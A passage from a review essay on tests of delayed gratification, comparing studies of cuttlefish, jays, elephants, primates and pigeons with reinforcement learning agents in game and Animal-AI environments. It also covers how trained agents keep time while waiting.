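Finally, the researchers tested how well each cuttlefish learned. They put a dark grey marker and a white marker in the tank, rewarded the animal for choosing one colour until it had learned the association, and then switched the reward to the other colour. This reversal-learning task requires the animal to drop a response that used to work. The cuttlefish that quickly learned the first association and then quickly adapted to the switch had also waited longest.

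Six animals are very few for a correlation. With Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree, a result from six animals is statistically significant only if the rankings disagree on at most one of the 15 pairs of animals. A sample this small can therefore reveal only an almost perfect relationship, and the true one may be weaker. The result also has a simpler possible explanation than a shared capacity for self-control. The animals had to learn what three symbols meant for the waiting test, so fast learners may have waited longer because they were surer that the triangle led to shrimp. Schnell herself said that linking self-control to intelligence would take other tests, such as spatial memory and object permanence, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*.

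### Jays and the link with other abilities

Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, used both of those tests in a study of ten Eurasian jays. Jays belong to the crow family, or corvids, and hide food to eat later. The birds first completed five tasks:

- remembering where something was (spatial memory)
- understanding that a hidden object still exists (object permanence)
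- telling stimuli apart (discrimination learning)
- applying a learned rule to new cases (generalisation learning)
- reversal learning

The researchers kept the number of trials low because they wanted to measure spontaneous performance and not the effects of training.

The waiting test resembled the one for cuttlefish, with a symbol on each drawer and a transparent top through which the birds could see the food. The delayed drawer held a mealworm, the favorite food of all ten birds. The drawer that opened at once held bread or cheese, which was the bird's second choice in one set of trials and its third choice in another. The delays ranged from 5 to 320 seconds. In the control, a second sheet of clear plastic kept the mealworm out of reach even after its drawer had moved forward, and the jays always took the bread or cheese.

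Maximum waits ranged from 20 to 320 seconds when the alternative was the second-choice food, and from 40 to 160 seconds when it was the third choice. The averages were almost the same, at 72 and 76 seconds, although a less tempting alternative should make waiting easier. One bird, Jaylo, accounts for much of this. She waited longest in the first set, but the researchers dropped her from the second because she had stopped eating the lesser food even in the control trials, which showed that she no longer had anything to resist. Without her, the average in the first set falls to about 44 seconds, so the other nine birds did wait longer when the alternative was less attractive.

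The jays that did best on the five tasks also waited longest. Kendall's correlation between task performance and waiting time was 0.956 with the second-choice food. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two measures ranked only one of the 45 pairs of birds differently. The correlation was 0.722 with the third-choice food and nine birds. Scores on the five tasks also correlated closely with one another, and a single factor accounted for 93.4% of their variation. Schnell and colleagues interpret this factor as general intelligence. They also cite an experiment by Beran and Hopkins (2018) in which chimpanzees with greater self-control did better across 13 cognitive tasks.

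But 93.4% is suspiciously high, since in people a general factor usually explains about half or less of the variation in a set of mental tests. The ten birds could have ranked in nearly the same order on every task because they differed in intelligence, or because they differed in appetite, attention or comfort in the testing compartment. Every task used food as the reward and required the bird to cooperate with an experimenter.

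The researchers consider whether the cleverer jays simply learned the rules of the waiting test faster. They reply that waiting correlated about equally with all five tasks, and that four of the five did not directly test whether a bird could inhibit a response. This is a good argument against inhibition alone explaining the correlation, but a weaker one against learning explaining it, because three of the tasks were learning tasks and the waiting test itself required training.

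### Elephants and inhibition without a delay

Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) tested elephants for inhibitory control, the second of the two abilities that biologists commonly attribute to a patient animal, in a task that involved no waiting. Their study, *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, included 16 elephants aged 4 to 60 at the National Elephant Institute in Thailand. Each elephant first learned to reach its trunk around an opaque box to an opening in the top or bottom to get a piece of fruit. The researchers then switched to a transparent box with small holes in the front, so the elephant could see and smell the fruit straight ahead and had to resist reaching directly for it.

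The transparent box made no measurable difference to how quickly the elephants found the opening. They took an average of 1.5 seconds in the last trial with the opaque box and 1.2 seconds in the first trial with the transparent one. Hope and colleagues point out that the elephants may have strong inhibition, or that the sight and smell of the fruit may have been too weak to create an impulse. A test of inhibition therefore needs evidence that the animal had an impulse to inhibit.

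In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave the elephants four trials with the opening on one side, then turned the box so that the opening faced another way. The average time to find it rose from 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, which suggests that the elephants first had to overcome the movement they had just learned. They improved quickly over the next few trials. Older elephants took longer after a change, and males and females did not differ.

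The results were less clear about whether individual elephants have a stable level of inhibitory control. Hope and colleagues calculated repeatability, the share of the variation in a score that comes from consistent differences between individuals. For the time taken to find the opening, repeatability was 0.26 in the first two sessions, 0.08 in the third and zero in the fourth, when the direction changed on every trial. An elephant's speed in one trial was therefore a poor predictor of its speed in another.

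Elephants had earlier done badly in the only other published test of their inhibitory control, the A-not-B task, in which an animal learns that food is in one place, watches someone move it, and must then search in the new place. Hope and colleagues suspect that the test suited elephants poorly because they rely less on sight than on smell, hearing and touch. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects more broadly to a survey of 36 species that used the A-not-B task and a transparent cylinder much like the elephants' box, arguing that the results do not provide insight into the evolution of self-control.

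Data from primates support treating the two kinds of test separately. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz found that tasks widely assumed to measure inhibition fall into two distinct groups. One requires strategic self-control, and the other is closer to detour or causal reasoning tasks. We therefore cannot infer from the elephants' success how long they would wait for better food.

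### How the procedure changes the wait

Even tests that do involve waiting can give very different results for the same species. The table shows some of the average wait times that Suter and colleagues list, all from delay choice experiments.

| Species | Average wait | Animals | Pieces of food, later or sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 4.9 seconds | 7 | 30 or 5 |
| Rat | 10.3 seconds | 21 | 3 or 1 |
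| Common marmoset | 14.4 seconds | 5 | 6 or 2 |
| Brown capuchin, first study | 21.7 seconds | 12 | 3 or 1 |
| Brown capuchin, second study | 81.1 seconds | 16 | 6 or 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, first study | 24.3 seconds | 12 | 3 or 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, second study | 38.8 seconds | 2 | 6 or 2 |
| Bonobo | 74.4 seconds | 5 | 6 or 2 |
| Chimpanzee | 122.6 seconds | 5 | 6 or 2 |

The two capuchin studies used the same reward ratio, yet their averages differ almost fourfold. Depending on the study, capuchins are either less patient than long-tailed macaques or more patient than bonobos. Differences between species are therefore hard to interpret unless the same researchers tested all the species in the same way.

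An animal's willingness to wait also depends on the type of reward. *Waiting for Better, But Not More* (Hillemann et al., 2014) shows that crows and ravens will wait for better food but are much less willing to wait for a larger amount, in both an exchange task and an accumulation task. Auersperg, Laumer and Bugnyar (2013) found a similar preference in Goffin's cockatoos, which are small parrots. The cuttlefish and the jays were waiting for better food, so their results may not apply to a test in which the animal waits for more of the same food.

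How much self-control capuchins appear to have also depends on whether the test lets them change their minds. Paglieri and colleagues gave 18 capuchins the hybrid delay task, in which the animal first chooses a reward and then has to wait with food in reach. The monkeys often chose the delayed reward but failed to wait for it, though they improved with experience. A delay choice task would have counted each of those first choices as a success. Chimpanzees did better on the hybrid task in Beran and colleagues (2014), generally waiting once they had chosen to.

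The pause after a reward can also affect the result. *Postreward Delays and Systematic Biases in Measures of Animal Temporal Discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) found that rhesus monkeys greatly underestimated these pauses, which are added to make all trials equally long. When the researchers made the pause more noticeable, the monkeys chose the larger, later reward more often. The rewards had not changed, and there is no reason to think the monkeys had gained self-control, so much of their apparent impatience came from failing to take the pause into account.

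Suter and colleagues argue that body size also complicates comparisons between species. Biologists have used the longer waits of large-brained primates as evidence that bigger brains provide better self-control. But these primates also have larger bodies, which use more energy, and this affects which reward brings the higher net energy gain. Picking up and eating food takes more energy than sitting still, and an animal that takes the small reward spends a larger share of its time eating. The extra energy use makes the small reward less favorable, and the effect is greatest in large animals.

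For chimpanzees, Suter and colleagues' model predicts a wait of about 94 seconds, not far from the observed 123. That figure assumes that a chimpanzee uses energy three times as fast while eating as while waiting. If it uses energy only twice as fast, the prediction falls to about 18 seconds. Suter and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio is hard to measure, and that their model cannot explain the waits of small monkeys such as marmosets. Their explanation is therefore a plausible alternative to the view that large-brained species have better self-control, but the data do not establish that it is correct.

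An experiment with rats fits their approach better. Chelonis and colleagues let rats pull one of two levers to get either a small reward after 0.1 seconds or a larger one after 6 seconds. When the researchers made both levers harder to pull, the rats chose the larger reward more often. A stiffer lever means that each reward takes more effort to obtain, which gives the rat a reason to choose the larger one. It is difficult to see why it would improve the rat's restraint.

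### Anticipation and restraint, or a learned response

On the cognitivist view, an animal that waits anticipates the later reward and restrains itself from taking the one in reach. On the behaviourist view, it has learned from experience which response is rewarded in which situation, and there is no need to assume that it has a goal in mind or an impulse to overcome.

Cognitivists point to what animals do while they wait. The University of Cambridge reports that the cuttlefish turned their bodies away from the prawn, as if to distract themselves, much as some of the Stanford children covered their eyes. *Chimpanzees Use Self-Distraction to Cope With Impulsivity* (Evans and Beran, 2007) provides the best evidence of this kind. In an accumulation task with sweets, chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys to play with. They also handled the toys more when the sweets were within reach than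 when the sweets were out of reach. If the chimpanzees had been playing out of boredom, access to the sweets should have made little difference to how much they played.

In their jay study, Schnell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more likely to choose a smaller, immediate reward when they had to hold something else in memory, which suggests that waiting depends on keeping the later reward in mind. They also cite evidence that people show more self-control when they have to give reasons for their choices. If waiting depends on such abilities in animals too, that would explain why jays and chimpanzees that wait longer tend to do better in other tests. But this evidence comes from people, and the correlations in animals could have other causes.

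Behaviourists can point to experiments in which changing the training or timing was enough to make an impatient animal choose the larger reward. In *Choice in a Self-Control Paradigm*, Mazur and Logue (1978) first gave pigeons a choice between a small and a large amount of food, both delivered after 6 seconds, then gradually shortened the delay to the small amount over thousands of trials until it came immediately. These pigeons then chose the larger, later amount more often than pigeons without this training.

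This result matters for the cuttlefish and the jays, because their delays also increased in steps. An animal that has just received good food for waiting 40 seconds may try waiting a little longer simply because waiting has always been rewarded. The jays' behaviour fits this explanation, since they often waited for roughly their own maximum time and gave up only when the delay went on for longer. Schnell and colleagues infer that the birds may not have been able to anticipate how long a delay would last, because otherwise they should have given up earlier. Anticipating the mealworm might still have helped them to wait, but they do not seem to have weighed it against a known delay.

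An added delay can improve an animal's choices even without long training. Zentall, Case and Berry (2017), in *Early Commitment Facilitates Optimal Choice by Pigeons*, gave pigeons two options that each provided the same food. The trial ended after that food if the pigeon chose the first option, but it could have the food from both if it chose the second. Pigeons usually fail to learn to choose the second option, but they did learn when the researchers made them wait about 20 seconds between choosing and receiving the first food.

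A cognitivist could say that immediate food provokes an impulsive choice, and that adding 20 seconds to the wait for both portions gives the pigeon a chance to choose more carefully. A behaviourist could say that the added delay changes the relative value of the second portion. The second portion originally takes several times as long to arrive as the first, but only slightly longer, in proportion, once 20 seconds are added to both waits. A hyperbolic discounter would then discount the two portions almost equally.

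The same disagreement arises when an animal seems to guard against its own impatience. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key, and a larger amount later if they left it alone. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. He then added another key, available earlier, and pecking it disabled the first. Three of the ten pigeons consistently used it. This looks like foresight, since the pigeon gives up an option that it would later find hard to resist. Hyperbolic discounting also predicts this behavior in an animal with no idea of temptation, because the animal values the larger reward more while both rewards are still some way off.

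Wait times alone therefore cannot decide between the two sides. The cognitivist can explain a short wait by weak restraint or by a sensible decision that the reward was not worth the delay. The behaviourist can explain a long wait by the animal's history of rewards, and success with a new symbol or food by its similarity to familiar ones. Both accounts are flexible enough to fit most results after the fact. To separate them, researchers need evidence about the process that produces the behaviour, or a situation in which the two accounts predict different results.

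Suter and colleagues suggest giving an animal the same rewards and delays in both a delay choice task and a delay maintenance task, and attributing any shorter wait in delay maintenance to the difficulty of resisting food within reach. This would improve on comparing raw wait times because it would remove differences in how much the animal values the rewards. But occasional mistakes would also shorten an animal's waits in delay maintenance, as they do for an artificial agent. The timing of the failures could help distinguish mistakes from difficulty resisting the food, since random mistakes should be spread through the delay, while the jays tended to give up near a limit of their own.

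## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds

Researchers have published very little direct evidence on how reinforcement learning agents behave in tests of delayed gratification. No study appears to have made such a test its main purpose or connected the result with a claim of superintelligence. Language models have had more attention, for instance in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026). *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) uses the marshmallow experiment as an example of children not choosing the option that would bring them the most reward.

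The evidence on delayed gratification in trained agents comes from a few video games, some tasks within larger sets of tests, and an informal demonstration. The agents are small and several years old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current systems could do. The experiments are more useful for showing how an agent can wait, or fail to wait, for reasons unrelated to patience.

### Games that mislead a learner

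*Superstition in the Network*, which describes the Flower game, is a study of games whose rewards lead a learner away from the best strategy. For each game, the researchers trained five agents from different seeds with Advantage Actor-Critic, a common algorithm. The agents learned from screen pixels over five million frames. The researchers also ran six planning programs, which can simulate the results of their moves but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each one.

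In Flower, a seed is worth nothing and a fully grown flower is worth 10 points. After the agent collects a flower, another starts to grow as soon as the agent moves off the spot. The agents' scores improved while they learned where the flowers were. Recordings show that the agents then settled on a circuit through all the flowers, and their scores fell as they got faster.

The researchers think the agent learned what a flower was worth while it was still slow. As it sped up, it lowered this estimate without linking the drop to its speed, and so lost the information that flowers had once been worth more. It could recover only by ignoring the rewards within reach.

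In Flower, an agent can wait because it is incompetent. The untrained agent never passed up a flower, but someone who recorded only the age of the flowers would conclude that it was patient and that training had made it impulsive. *On the universal definition of intelligence* raises the same problem for the marshmallow test. A subject that ends up with more marshmallows may have foreseen the outcome, or may have wanted one immediately and made the wrong choice.

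Researchers could separate these explanations by starting the agent next to a seed. An agent that expects the flower to grow should still wait, while one that waited only because it was slow should collect the seed early.

Three other games in the study also involve giving up something now for a later benefit. The table compares the trained agents' average scores with those of the planning programs.

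| Game | Trained agents | Best planning program | Worst planning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6.8 |
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1.0 |

DeceptiCoins resembles a delay choice. One path has a few coins close by, the other has more coins further away, and the agent cannot turn back after entering one. The agents learned to take the better path on two small levels, although learning took several times longer on the second. On the largest level they took the path with the nearby coins. The choice was the same on all three levels, so the agents probably failed on the largest because they rarely explored far enough to find the better reward.

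In WaferThinMints, an agent earns a point for each mint it eats, but the tenth kills it and takes away 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down mints at random and can trap the agent, forcing it to eat one. The safest plan is therefore to avoid the mints until near the end of the game and then eat up to nine. The agents instead rushed to eat the first mints, then tried to avoid the rest until they were trapped. They were still improving when training stopped, so more training might have helped.

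In Invest, the agent has to give up points it already has. The agent collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60 steps, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90 steps. Early in training, the agents used all three by accident. They soon learned to avoid the immediate loss, and stopped using first the blue banker, then the red and finally the green. They later went back to the green banker after learning to predict when its payment would arrive. All five agents ended up with this strategy, although the red banker pays best overall.

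Discounting may explain part of this behaviour. By the waiting rule, the green banker is worth using for an agent with a discount factor above 0.983, the red banker above 0.987, and the blue banker above 0.992. An agent with the common setting of 0.99 would be right to avoid the blue banker. But it should value the red banker's offer at a gain of 1.2 points and the green banker's at only 0.7, so avoiding the red banker looks like a failure to learn. These agents still learned to accept a loss for a later gain, and they outscored five of the six planning programs.

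### The Animal-AI Environment

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated laboratory in which researchers can recreate animal psychology experiments for programs or for people at a keyboard. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater et al., 2023) describes a walled square arena 40 units across. The agent is one unit wide and looks like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig. It sees the arena from its own position and chooses one of nine actions at each step, including moving, turning and doing nothing.

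Food takes the form of coloured spheres, and larger spheres give more reward. Touching a green sphere ends the episode, while the agent can collect a yellow one and carry on. The agent also loses a little reward on every step, which adds up to 1 point over the full time limit. Voudouris and colleagues compare this penalty to withholding food from laboratory animals before an experiment to make them eager to get it.

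In a delay task, this loss penalizes waiting. An agent that waits for half the time limit loses half a point, so even without discounting, waiting is worthwhile only if it brings more than half a point in extra food. Researchers can remove the penalty by removing the time limit, but an agent trained with the penalty may still have learned to hurry.

The environment comes with three kinds of agent. Random agents choose actions by chance, providing a baseline for the score an agent can get without skill. Hand-coded agents follow fixed rules, such as moving towards visible food and turning when they get stuck. The learning agents include Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model of how its surroundings change.

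The main set of tests, the Animal-AI Testbed, contains 900 tasks. It has ten levels of 30 tasks each, and each task has three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position. The levels range from finding food in an open arena to moving objects to reach it. The delay tasks are mainly in the second level, Preferences, which also contains mazes where the agent chooses between two paths.

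### Children and competition entries

These tasks were first used in a 2019 competition. Developers knew which objects could appear but had not seen the tasks, so this was a held-out test. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the competing programs, most of them reinforcement learning agents, with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children scored 0.61 on average and the programs 0.34.

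Two of the 40 tasks tested delayed gratification, and the paper gives separate results on them for the two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr. These results are the closest thing to a direct delay test of trained agents. In one task, a green sphere and then two yellow ones fell off a ramp. An agent got the most points by leaving the green sphere alone until it had collected the yellow ones. Ironbar succeeded, but Trrrrr and the average child did poorly. In the other task, the agent's view went dark at intervals. Trrrrr succeeded and ironbar failed.

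If either program had a robust ability to delay gratification, we would expect it to pass both tasks, unless the blackouts caused separate problems. We would also expect two successes in four attempts from tossing a coin. Ironbar may have done better on the first delay task because it could cope with the ramp, as it had also passed two obstacle tasks with ramps that Trrrrr failed. Trrrrr's developers had rewarded it for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps, and this habit may have interfered with waiting.

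The children's poor results raise doubts about the task. Preschool children at Stanford often waited for minutes with real treats in front of them, so it would be surprising if older children could not leave a simulated green ball alone until the yellow ones had come down. The older children had watched a video explaining the rules, but they may not have realised in time that more food was coming, or may have struggled with the controls. Across the 40 tasks, Voudouris and colleagues found that experience with video games explained differences between the children better than age did. If children fail the delay task for such reasons, the task has poor construct validity as a test of patience, and a program's failure is equally hard to interpret.

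These problems don't show up in scores for the whole Preferences level, on which the children and the programs did not differ significantly. A randomly chosen program would outscore a randomly chosen child about 43% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 3% on the level with static obstacles. But only one of the four preference tasks involved a delay. Trrrrr failed that task and was still at the 72nd percentile of the children's scores for the level. Ironbar passed it but was only at the 38th, partly because it did badly in a simple choice between a good green sphere and a harmful red one.

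### PPO and Dreamer-v3 on the preference tasks

In a 2023 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 themselves and tested them on all 900 tasks. Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on the Preferences level, while PPO was at or near chance on most levels. Ironbar and Trrrrr did about as well on Preferences as children aged 6 to 10, though the children's data covered only a subset of the tasks. Voudouris and colleagues do not report separate scores for the delay tasks, so Dreamer-v3 could have beaten chance by choosing the right path in mazes, without passing any delay task.

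PPO and Dreamer-v3 were also tested partly on tasks they had trained on. They trained for 25 million steps on a growing set of tasks that eventually included one variant of every task in the testbed. These made up a third of the test tasks, and the rest were close variations. Even with this advantage, they did worse than ironbar and Trrrrr, whose developers had not seen the tasks. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in the competition and PPO 61st out of 64, one place below the random agent.

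The researchers also estimated each agent's odds of passing a task across all levels, compared with the random agent's.

| Agent | Odds of passing, as a multiple of the random agent's |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 47.2 |
| Trrrrr | 22.1 |
| Ironbar | 21.9 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 |
| Hand-coded agent | 6.2 |
| PPO | 0.6 (not significantly different from 1) |

The hand-coded agent only moves towards food and cannot expect a better reward later, yet it did almost as well as Dreamer-v3. An agent can therefore get a respectable score on the testbed without being able to delay gratification.

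PPO's low score does not show impatience either. In a separate experiment, PPO did not learn in two million steps to press a button and then collect the food that appeared. Even when it was trained through a series of easier stages, beginning right in front of the button, it did not do significantly better than the random agent. An agent with such basic difficulties may fail a delay task without having learned that there are two rewards to choose between. The algorithm is not necessarily the cause, because ironbar and Trrrrr are both customised versions of PPO with their own training programmes.

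### A limbed agent and a sinking pillar

In the Animal-AI Environment, the agent slides around the arena without controlling any limbs. *Articulated Animal AI* gives it a soft body with a head, four legs and eight joints, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. The new environment's Preferences level includes the task with green food within reach and larger yellow food on a sinking pillar. The paper reports no results from agents on this or any other task.

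In this task, green food is worth its size in points and ends the episode, while yellow food is worth half its size and doesn't end it. If the green piece has a size of 1 and the yellow piece a size of 3, an agent that eats the green piece immediately gets 1 point. An agent that waits can eat the yellow piece first and then the green, for a total of 2.5 points. As in versions of the marshmallow test with a second marshmallow, the patient subject gets the small reward as well.

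An agent might pass this test simply because it is drawn to larger objects. It would go to the pillar and stay there because the yellow food was still out of reach, without having resisted the green food. Suter and colleagues explain that biologists can use an accumulation task to keep an animal from choosing the later reward just because it looks bigger.

The agent's body causes a further difficulty, similar to the one in Flower. An agent that can barely walk may leave the green food untouched for a long time. Researchers would first have to show that the agent reaches green food quickly when no yellow food is around, which they could do using the environment's simpler levels.

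The agent's waiting could also be affected by a small reward it receives on every step, which the paper says is meant to encourage it to explore and make decisions. If this reward is positive, as the paper states, the agent earns more by making the episode last longer, so it has a reason to leave the green food alone even if it has learned nothing about the yellow food. If the reward is instead a penalty, which would fit its purpose better, each step of waiting lowers the agent's total reward. Which it is is worth checking before using the task.

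The other detail is that the environment gives more practice on training tasks where the agent's recent scores vary widely relative to their average. This assumes that steady scores mean the agent has either mastered the task or stopped making progress. But an agent that always eats the green food at once also gets steady scores, so the environment would offer the delay task less often just when the agent needed more chances to discover the yellow food.

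### Simple programs that pass a marshmallow task

The clearest report of success concerns two much simpler programs. In *Beyond the Marshmallow test*, a post to an online discussion group, Hammer (2021) objected to psychologists' common view that self-control is the same as the ability to delay gratification. To show that this ability requires little, he gave both programs a version of the marshmallow test in which the subject can learn from a few practice runs that waiting earns a second marshmallow.

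One program was a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Hammer added eligibility traces, which give earlier actions part of the credit for a later reward. The program can then connect the second marshmallow with its earlier decision not to eat the first, although it has no explicit plan.

The other program, OpenNARS for Applications, is a reasoning system that learns which events follow which and uses this knowledge to pursue its goals. Hammer ran it without the mechanisms for reasoning about itself that a fuller version has.

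Hammer reports that neither program had difficulty with the task. He concludes that delaying gratification is easy even for current AI, and that passing the test cannot show that a system has the mechanisms for reasoning about itself that he considers important for self-control. He suggests that researchers look for better experiments for both cephalopods and machines. In reply, Robert Johansson proposed the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the subject learns a rule for sorting cards and the experimenter then changes the rule without warning.

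The demonstration is weak as a measurement, because the post omits the length of the delay and the number of times Hammer trained each program. It works better as a counterexample, since one program that learns to wait without any representation of itself is enough to show that waiting does not require self-representation. Children and cuttlefish may still wait in a different way from a Q-learner.

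The demonstration also does not show how hard the task was. A program is much less likely to find the later reward by accident when the wait is long, so Hammer's conclusion that the test is too easy may hold only for short waits, or for programs that get some help in finding that reward.

### Missing controls

An agent could do well in each of these tasks without weighing the later reward against the delay. The table lists a likely alternative explanation for success in each task and a control that would test it.

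| Experiment | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | The agent is too slow to collect food early | Start the agent next to a seed |
| Delay tasks given to ironbar and Trrrrr | The agent has learned to collect yellow food before green | Show yellow food that never comes within reach |
| PPO and Dreamer-v3 on Preferences | The agent succeeds on mazes or on tasks it has practised | Score new delay tasks separately |
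| Sinking pillar | The agent is drawn to the larger object | Use later food that looks no bigger |
| Hammer's marshmallow task | The agent has learned one fixed response | Change the delay and the rewards after training |

Researchers could build most of these controls in the Animal-AI Environment. For example, they could put yellow food behind a transparent wall to copy the control in which cuttlefish could see a shrimp but never reach it. An agent that weighs its options should then take the green food, while one that has only learned to collect yellow food first would keep ignoring the green food. The environment also has signs with symbols, which could show whether the food will become available. Researchers could also use ripening food, which becomes more valuable without getting bigger.

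More training runs would also help. *Superstition in the Network* is the only one of these studies to report several runs of the same agent. Ironbar and Trrrrr are each a single trained program, and the statistical analysis of PPO and Dreamer-v3 treats each agent as one participant. Retraining any of these agents with a new seed might reverse its result on a delay task.

None of the studies reports wait times. They give total scores or pass/fail results, so an agent that took the green food just before the yellow arrived looks the same as one that took it immediately. Researchers could still find out how long the competition entries waited, because the competition recorded each program's position at every step. Those records should show when ironbar and Trrrrr reached the green food and whether they had held back before taking it.

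## How trained agents keep time while they wait

A record of wait times would show how long an agent waited, but not how it knew when to act. Some waits need no sense of time because a visible event marks the moment to act. A child can respond when the experimenter comes back, and a cuttlefish can respond when a door opens, however long the wait. Timing matters when there is no visible signal, or when the subject has to judge whether the reward is still worth the remaining delay.

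### Memory or a cue

A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone. Suppose an agent with such a network has to wait 50 steps in front of a scene that never changes. Step 50 looks the same as step 5, so the agent is equally likely to act at either. If it acts with a probability of 1 in 50 at each step, it waits 50 steps on average, but only about 8% of its waits end between steps 45 and 55.

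A recurrent network feeds some of its own activity back into itself at the next step, so its internal state can change while the scene stays the same. A feedforward agent has to rely on something in the world that changes, such as the sinking pillar or the agent's own position. If the agent walks along a wall, it sees something different at each step and can learn to act when it reaches a particular spot.

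An agent can use its position to keep time, but only for a limited number of steps. If it always does the same thing in the same situation, it starts repeating a loop as soon as it returns to a square it has already visited. In a world of 15 squares where nothing else changes, it can time at most about 15 steps.

Two agents could therefore get the same score on a delay task, one by using memory and the other by moving around. Researchers could tell them apart by preventing both from moving during the wait, since only the agent that uses memory should still act on time.

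### Counters and movement-based clocks

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found both methods in agents trained on the same task. They used Psychlab, a simulated laboratory where an agent looks at a screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red flash started an interval and a yellow flash ended it. The agent then had to wait the same amount of time before looking at a target. The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds, and the agent earned a reward if its wait was close enough to the interval.

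The researchers trained recurrent and feedforward agents from 15 seeds. The recurrent agents used long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, and became almost perfectly accurate. They also reproduced intervals they had not been trained on, including some outside the trained range. The feedforward agents learned more slowly and less precisely, but they still matched the intervals well. They tended to wait too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and they did worse on new intervals.

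To see how the recurrent agents kept time, the researchers recorded 128 units inside the network and summarised their activity with the single pattern that accounted for the most variation. This activity rose steadily from the red flash to the yellow one, then took the same amount of time to fall back to its starting level. In effect, the network had learned to count up and then back down, while the agent's gaze stayed near the centre of the screen for most of the interval.

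The feedforward agents used their gaze to time the interval. After the red flash, the gaze followed much the same path on every trial. At the yellow flash, it switched to a second path, which led to the target. The longer the interval, the further the gaze moved along the first path and the further it then had to go along the second. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after *stigmergy*, the biologists' term for animals coordinating through changes they make to their surroundings. They compare it to an experiment in which rats learned to time an interval by filling it with a fixed routine of movements.

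The feedforward agent represents the delay only in a qualified sense. The activity of its hidden units also differed with the length of the interval, so a researcher could estimate the elapsed time from it. But the network stored nothing, so the units could only reflect what the agent was looking at. The agent kept track of elapsed time through the position of its gaze, and would have lost track if something had moved its gaze.

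Researchers could test this by pushing the gaze further along its path partway through an interval. The feedforward agent should then respond too early, while a recurrent agent that relied only on its internal count should still respond on time. The same reasoning applies to any agent that moves during a delay task. Its movements might look like self-distraction, as when a chimpanzee plays with toys, but actually be how it keeps track of the delay.

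### Memory for short and long delays

An agent may fail at long delays because its memory handles them badly, even if its discount factor makes the wait worthwhile. In *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025) built an agent meant to learn about short and long delays equally easily. They based its memory on a model of how mammals keep time.

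The memory has two layers. Each unit in the first layer responds to an event and then fades at its own rate. After *t* steps, its activity has fallen to

e^(−st)

where *s* sets how fast it fades. A unit with *s* = 0.1 falls to 37% of its starting activity after 10 steps, and a unit with *s* = 0.01 does so after 100. The second layer combines these fading signals so that its units become active one after another, each at a particular time after the event. The times are spaced by a constant ratio, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Doubling a delay therefore shifts the activity along by the same number of units, whether the delay grows from 10 steps to 20 or from 100 to 200. The researchers calculated the connections in both layers beforehand and kept them fixed, so the agent had to learn only how to act on the result.

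In one task, the agent had to judge whether an interval was short or long and then turn left or right in a T-shaped maze. The researchers varied the time scale, with intervals of 30 to 48 steps in one version and 300 to 480 in another. The new agent learned at about the same speed at every scale. LSTM agents learned a simplified version of the task at speeds that depended on the scale, but did not learn the version with realistic three-dimensional images.

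Kabir and colleagues also tested both agents on a simplified version of the task that Deverett and colleagues had used. After 100,000 trials, the new agent's accuracy averaged 85% over ten trained intervals of 10 to 100 steps, compared with 29% for the LSTM agent. The LSTM agent was perfect at 10 steps but succeeded only about 10% of the time at 100. The new agent did worse on an untrained interval of 15 steps, where its accuracy was 20%, compared with 60% for the LSTM agent. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM agent might have learned every interval with much more training, and the earlier results of Deverett and colleagues support this. The new memory therefore speeds up learning, but does not necessarily expand what an agent can eventually learn.

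In another experiment, Kabir and colleagues added a processing step that ignores how far the activity has shifted. After training at one time scale, the agent performed perfectly at two and four times that scale without further training. This generalisation would be a drawback in a delay test, because an agent that treats delays of 20 and 80 steps as the same cannot weigh the length of the delay against the size of the reward.

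The researchers also looked for units resembling time cells, neurons that fire at particular moments after an event. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) had already shown that such units emerge in recurrent agents. Kabir and colleagues found them in all three agents they examined, one with the new memory, one with an LSTM and one with a simpler recurrent network. But the recordings came from the three-dimensional maze, which agents with the LSTM or the simpler network had failed to learn. Evidently, a network can contain a signal of elapsed time even when the agent can't use it well.

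### Timing in a simulated kitchen

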